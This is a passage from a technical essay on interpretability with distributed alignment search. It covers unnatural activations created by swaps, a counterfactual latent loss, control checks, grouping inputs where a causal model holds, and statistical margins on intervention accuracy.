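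The argument against rotations is that some concepts don't seem to have a linear form. Researchers have reported nonlinear encodings of syntactic structure and of sequences in recurrent networks, and have found days of the week arranged on a circle and numbers on a helix. The last two are less of a problem for DAS than they appear. A circle, for example, lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate that plane and swap the whole position on the circle. Ransome found a harder case, in which the positions of people in a list are encoded on a curve whose shape changes with another variable.

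Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the type of map case by case, using linear maps if there is reason to expect a linear encoding. For more flexible maps, I would also require that the same map fail on an untrained network. Without that control, a high score from a nonlinear map is almost no evidence about the network.

### Activations that no input produces

Even when the map is only a rotation, a swap can produce an activation that the network never computes from a real input. Suppose the activations for plural subjects fill a disk of radius 1 around (0, 0). If the source is at (1, 0) and the base at (0, 1), taking the first number from the source and the second from the base gives (1, 1). This point is 1.41 from the center, so it is outside the disk, although both subjects were plural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that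 the only convex shapes that avoid this are boxes whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates.

The experiment is also meant to produce some unnatural activations. For example, perfectly swapping the continent from Tokyo into Paris should produce an activation that represents a French city in Asia.

The study measures how far swapped activations are from natural ones with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance that points in one set must move to match the other. Two sets of natural activations also differ a little, so the comparison needs a baseline. All three methods tested produced distances above the baseline: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with an SAE, and swapping with Boundless DAS.

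The result can still be right when the distance is large. The study calls a change harmless if it lies in the null space of the next layer's weights, and extends this to any change that doesn't affect the output of all the later layers together. For example, later layers might use only the sign of a number that is about 1 in short sentences and about 3 in long ones. A swap could put a 1 into a long sentence, which never happens naturally, but the answer would be the same.

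Whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim being made. A change that doesn't affect the final answer might still alter an intermediate step, which matters if the claim is about that step.

The harmful cases activate parts of the network that natural inputs don't activate. The study gives a small example with three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network answers "A" if the units' outputs add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. A researcher subtracts the average B activation from the average A activation and adds the result to each B activation, which should turn B into A.

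| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second example | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B, both examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first example, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B, second example, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The answer changes to "A" in both examples. In the first, the change happens through unit 3, which no natural input activates, so we learn little about how the network recognizes A. In the second, it happens through unit 1, which the network also uses for natural A inputs.

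Harmful changes can also stay hidden. In an extended version of the network, unit 3 also contributes to a third answer, "C", which depends on a signal from the context. After the change, the network answers "C" whenever the signal is above 0.75, whereas on natural inputs it never does so when the signal is below 1. A researcher who tested only contexts with signals below 0.75 would miss this.

### Training swaps to stay close to natural activations

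The study's remedy is an extra term in the DAS loss, called the counterfactual latent loss. For each swap, the researcher works out which values the causal model's variables should have afterwards, finds natural inputs with those values and averages their activations. The term penalizes the distance between the swapped activation and this average, as well as any difference in direction. A weight sets how much the term counts compared with the usual loss.

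With Boundless DAS on the price-range task, small weights reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering IIA. The researchers also tried a version that replaces the usual loss and applies only to the subspaces that hold the variables. On artificial data with ten classes, it cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and raised IIA from 99.7% to 99.9%. It also transferred better when they trained the map on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across these runs, the distance in training explained 73% of the variation in transfer accuracy.

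The remedy needs natural inputs with the expected combination of values, and none exist for a French city in Asia. Averages can also be unnatural. In the example with three units, the average of the two A activations gives a sum of exactly 0, so the network would answer "B". The researchers note that a smaller distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't remove it. I expect a smaller distance to help least with parasite features, because swaps that use them can end up among natural activations.

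### Six checks

Each of the following tests rules out one of these problems, but no single test rules out all of them. Most of the examples come from experiments described in earlier sections.

| Check | What it can rule out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New entities and new wording | The map memorized its training pairs | Alpaca: IIA of 0.94 on the training price range and 0.95 on a new one. Untrained LLaMA: 0 on the new one |
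| Random subspace of the same size | The score comes from the mix of answers in the test pairs | Alpaca: 0.83 with the learned rotation, 0.53 with a random one |
| Untrained network | The search is flexible enough to create the behavior | BERT: 0.95 when trained, 0.39 with random weights |
| Whole-activation swap as a ceiling | The effect is larger than this location could normally have | GPT-2 small's MLP: 46.7% for one direction, −8% for everything |
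| Attributes that should stay fixed | The subspace also holds other attributes | DAS on a city's country: Cause 83.8, Iso 30.1 |
| Probe inside the subspace | The subspace holds a different variable from the one it is named after | Arithmetic statements: a probe for the truth was at chance, a probe for the model's verdict was always right |

Held-out tests vary a lot in difficulty. The nonlinear maps in Pythia passed a test with new sentences but failed one with new names, so the test set should share as little as possible with the training set apart from the concept.

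A random subspace is an easy control to run, but it is also easy to beat because it is untrained. It shows how well a subspace scores on the test pairs without a search, but not how well a search could score when there is nothing to find. Measuring that requires training DAS on a false hypothesis or on a network that has learned nothing.

The blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* (2026) applied both checks to the BERT entailment experiment. It first repeated the original experiment at layer 9, with 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable, and got an IIA of 0.87 to 0.95 in three runs, compared with 1.00 in the original paper. When every weight in BERT was randomized, the same search reached at most 0.39. With the trained network, IIA was 0.51 when the counterfactual labels were shuffled and 0.50 when the causal model's two variables were random. So the rotation couldn't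 fit arbitrary answers, at least in this experiment.

The untrained score of 0.39 is oddly low. On balanced pairs, a network that always gives the same answer would be right half the time, so either the pairs were not balanced or the score isn't plain accuracy. The gap between this score and 0.95 is large enough that this probably doesn't affect the conclusion.

In another test, the author randomized the layers one after another from the top:

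| Randomized part | BERT's own F1 score on the task | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| final classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| classifier and layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| classifier and layers 9 to 11 | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| classifier and layers 7 to 11 | 0.333 | 0.350 |

The post counts this as a pass because IIA falls as more of the network is destroyed. I think the second and third rows are also a warning. IIA was far above the network's own score in both, probably because training the rotation made up for some of the damage. Since IIA can reach 0.68 in a network that can no longer do the task, scores in this range need a control.

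The author also acknowledges testing only obviously wrong causal models. Plausible wrong models are harder to rule out. For example, two incorrect programs for Alpaca's price task scored 0.70 and 0.72. The result also concerns rotations, whereas nonlinear maps reached 100% on untrained Pythia models, so researchers have to repeat the untrained-network test for the kind of map and the subspace size they use.

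The last two checks in the table cover only the attributes and rival variables that someone has listed. The probe also needs its own held-out examples, because it can memorize its training data.

### Finding the inputs for which the causal model holds

An IIA of 78% could mean that every swap is a little unreliable, or that the causal model is right for most inputs and wrong for the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, describe a way to tell these apart:

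1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a location or subspace for the variable, with DAS or another method.
3. Swap every pair of inputs in both directions, and connect two inputs if both swaps give the expected answer. Then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, using either labels chosen by the researcher or SAE features.

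One test used a GPT-2 small model trained to evaluate the formula (P and Q) or R. DAS found an early location where swapping the final answer worked about 78% of the time. The search for groups of inputs showed that the swaps worked among those where "P and Q" was false. For those inputs the answer is R, so the location seems to hold R rather than the final answer.

The numbers fit this explanation. If the swap transfers only R, and P, Q and R are each true half the time, a random pair should give the expected answer in 26 of 32 cases, or 81%. Li and colleagues then added "P and Q" to the causal model as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which led them to the full formula.

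Another experiment tested how Gemma-2-2B-Instruct keeps track of ten people and the drinks they pour. The causal model has a variable for the position of the person in question. Only 24% of pairs were connected. Swaps worked for the first three positions and the last one, and mostly failed for the six in between. A classifier based on SAE features could pick out a set of new inputs on which IIA was 98%.

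In their third test, they trained MDAS on RAVEL to isolate a city's language in Llama-3.1 8B. IIA on held-out data was only 14.3%. MIB's score of 70 for DAS on the same attribute and model isn't comparable, because a swap that does nothing scores about 50 there.

The groups in this test were English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general. The scores don't fully support this conclusion, because when both cities are English-speaking, the expected answer after the swap is still "English", and a subspace with no information about language would pass too. Before calling a group well explained, a researcher should check that it contains enough pairs whose answer should change after the swap.

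### How certain is an intervention score?

An IIA is an average over a sample of swaps, so it has a margin of error, which researchers often leave out. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides methods for calculating it. The researcher first states which inputs and which swaps the claim is about. For n randomly chosen swaps, a standard bound then guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the measured average is within

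√(ln 40 / 2n)

of the true one. For 64 swaps the margin is 17 percentage points, so a measured IIA of 80% is compatible with anything from 63% to 97%. For 1,000 swaps it is 4.3 points.

This bound assumes that the researcher fixes the number of swaps in advance and tests one claim. Someone who tries 32 layers and reports the best should divide the 5% risk of error among the layers, which raises the margin for 1,000 swaps from 4.3 to 6.0 points. Someone who checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good needs a wider interval that stays valid at every check. For 5,000 swaps, the simplest such interval has a margin of 4.6 points, compared with 1.9 for a single check.

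Asiaee recommends a more efficient interval that narrows when the results vary little. In tests on GPT-2 small, it took 357 samples to certify that a set of 13 attention heads restores at least 95% of the model's behavior on the indirect object task. The simpler interval could not certify this with 2,000. Researchers can also sample more of the swaps that are likely to fail, using weights to correct for the uneven sampling. This helps to find failures but can slow certification. In one case it raised the number of samples needed from 64 to 131.

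The choice of swaps can matter more than the margin. Asiaee reduced a layer in an image classifier from 512 units to 256, then tested how often the smaller and original versions gave the same answers when both received the same swaps. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. A score is therefore incomplete without a description of the swaps.

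Asiaee did not test subspaces learned by DAS, but the same calculation applies to them if the test pairs are separate from the training pairs. The calculation reliably estimates the score, but it does not show whether the subspace is the one the network uses. In the small copying network from the last section, swapping along the misleading direction gives the expected answer for every pair of inputs, so more tests would only bring the certified score closer to 100%.
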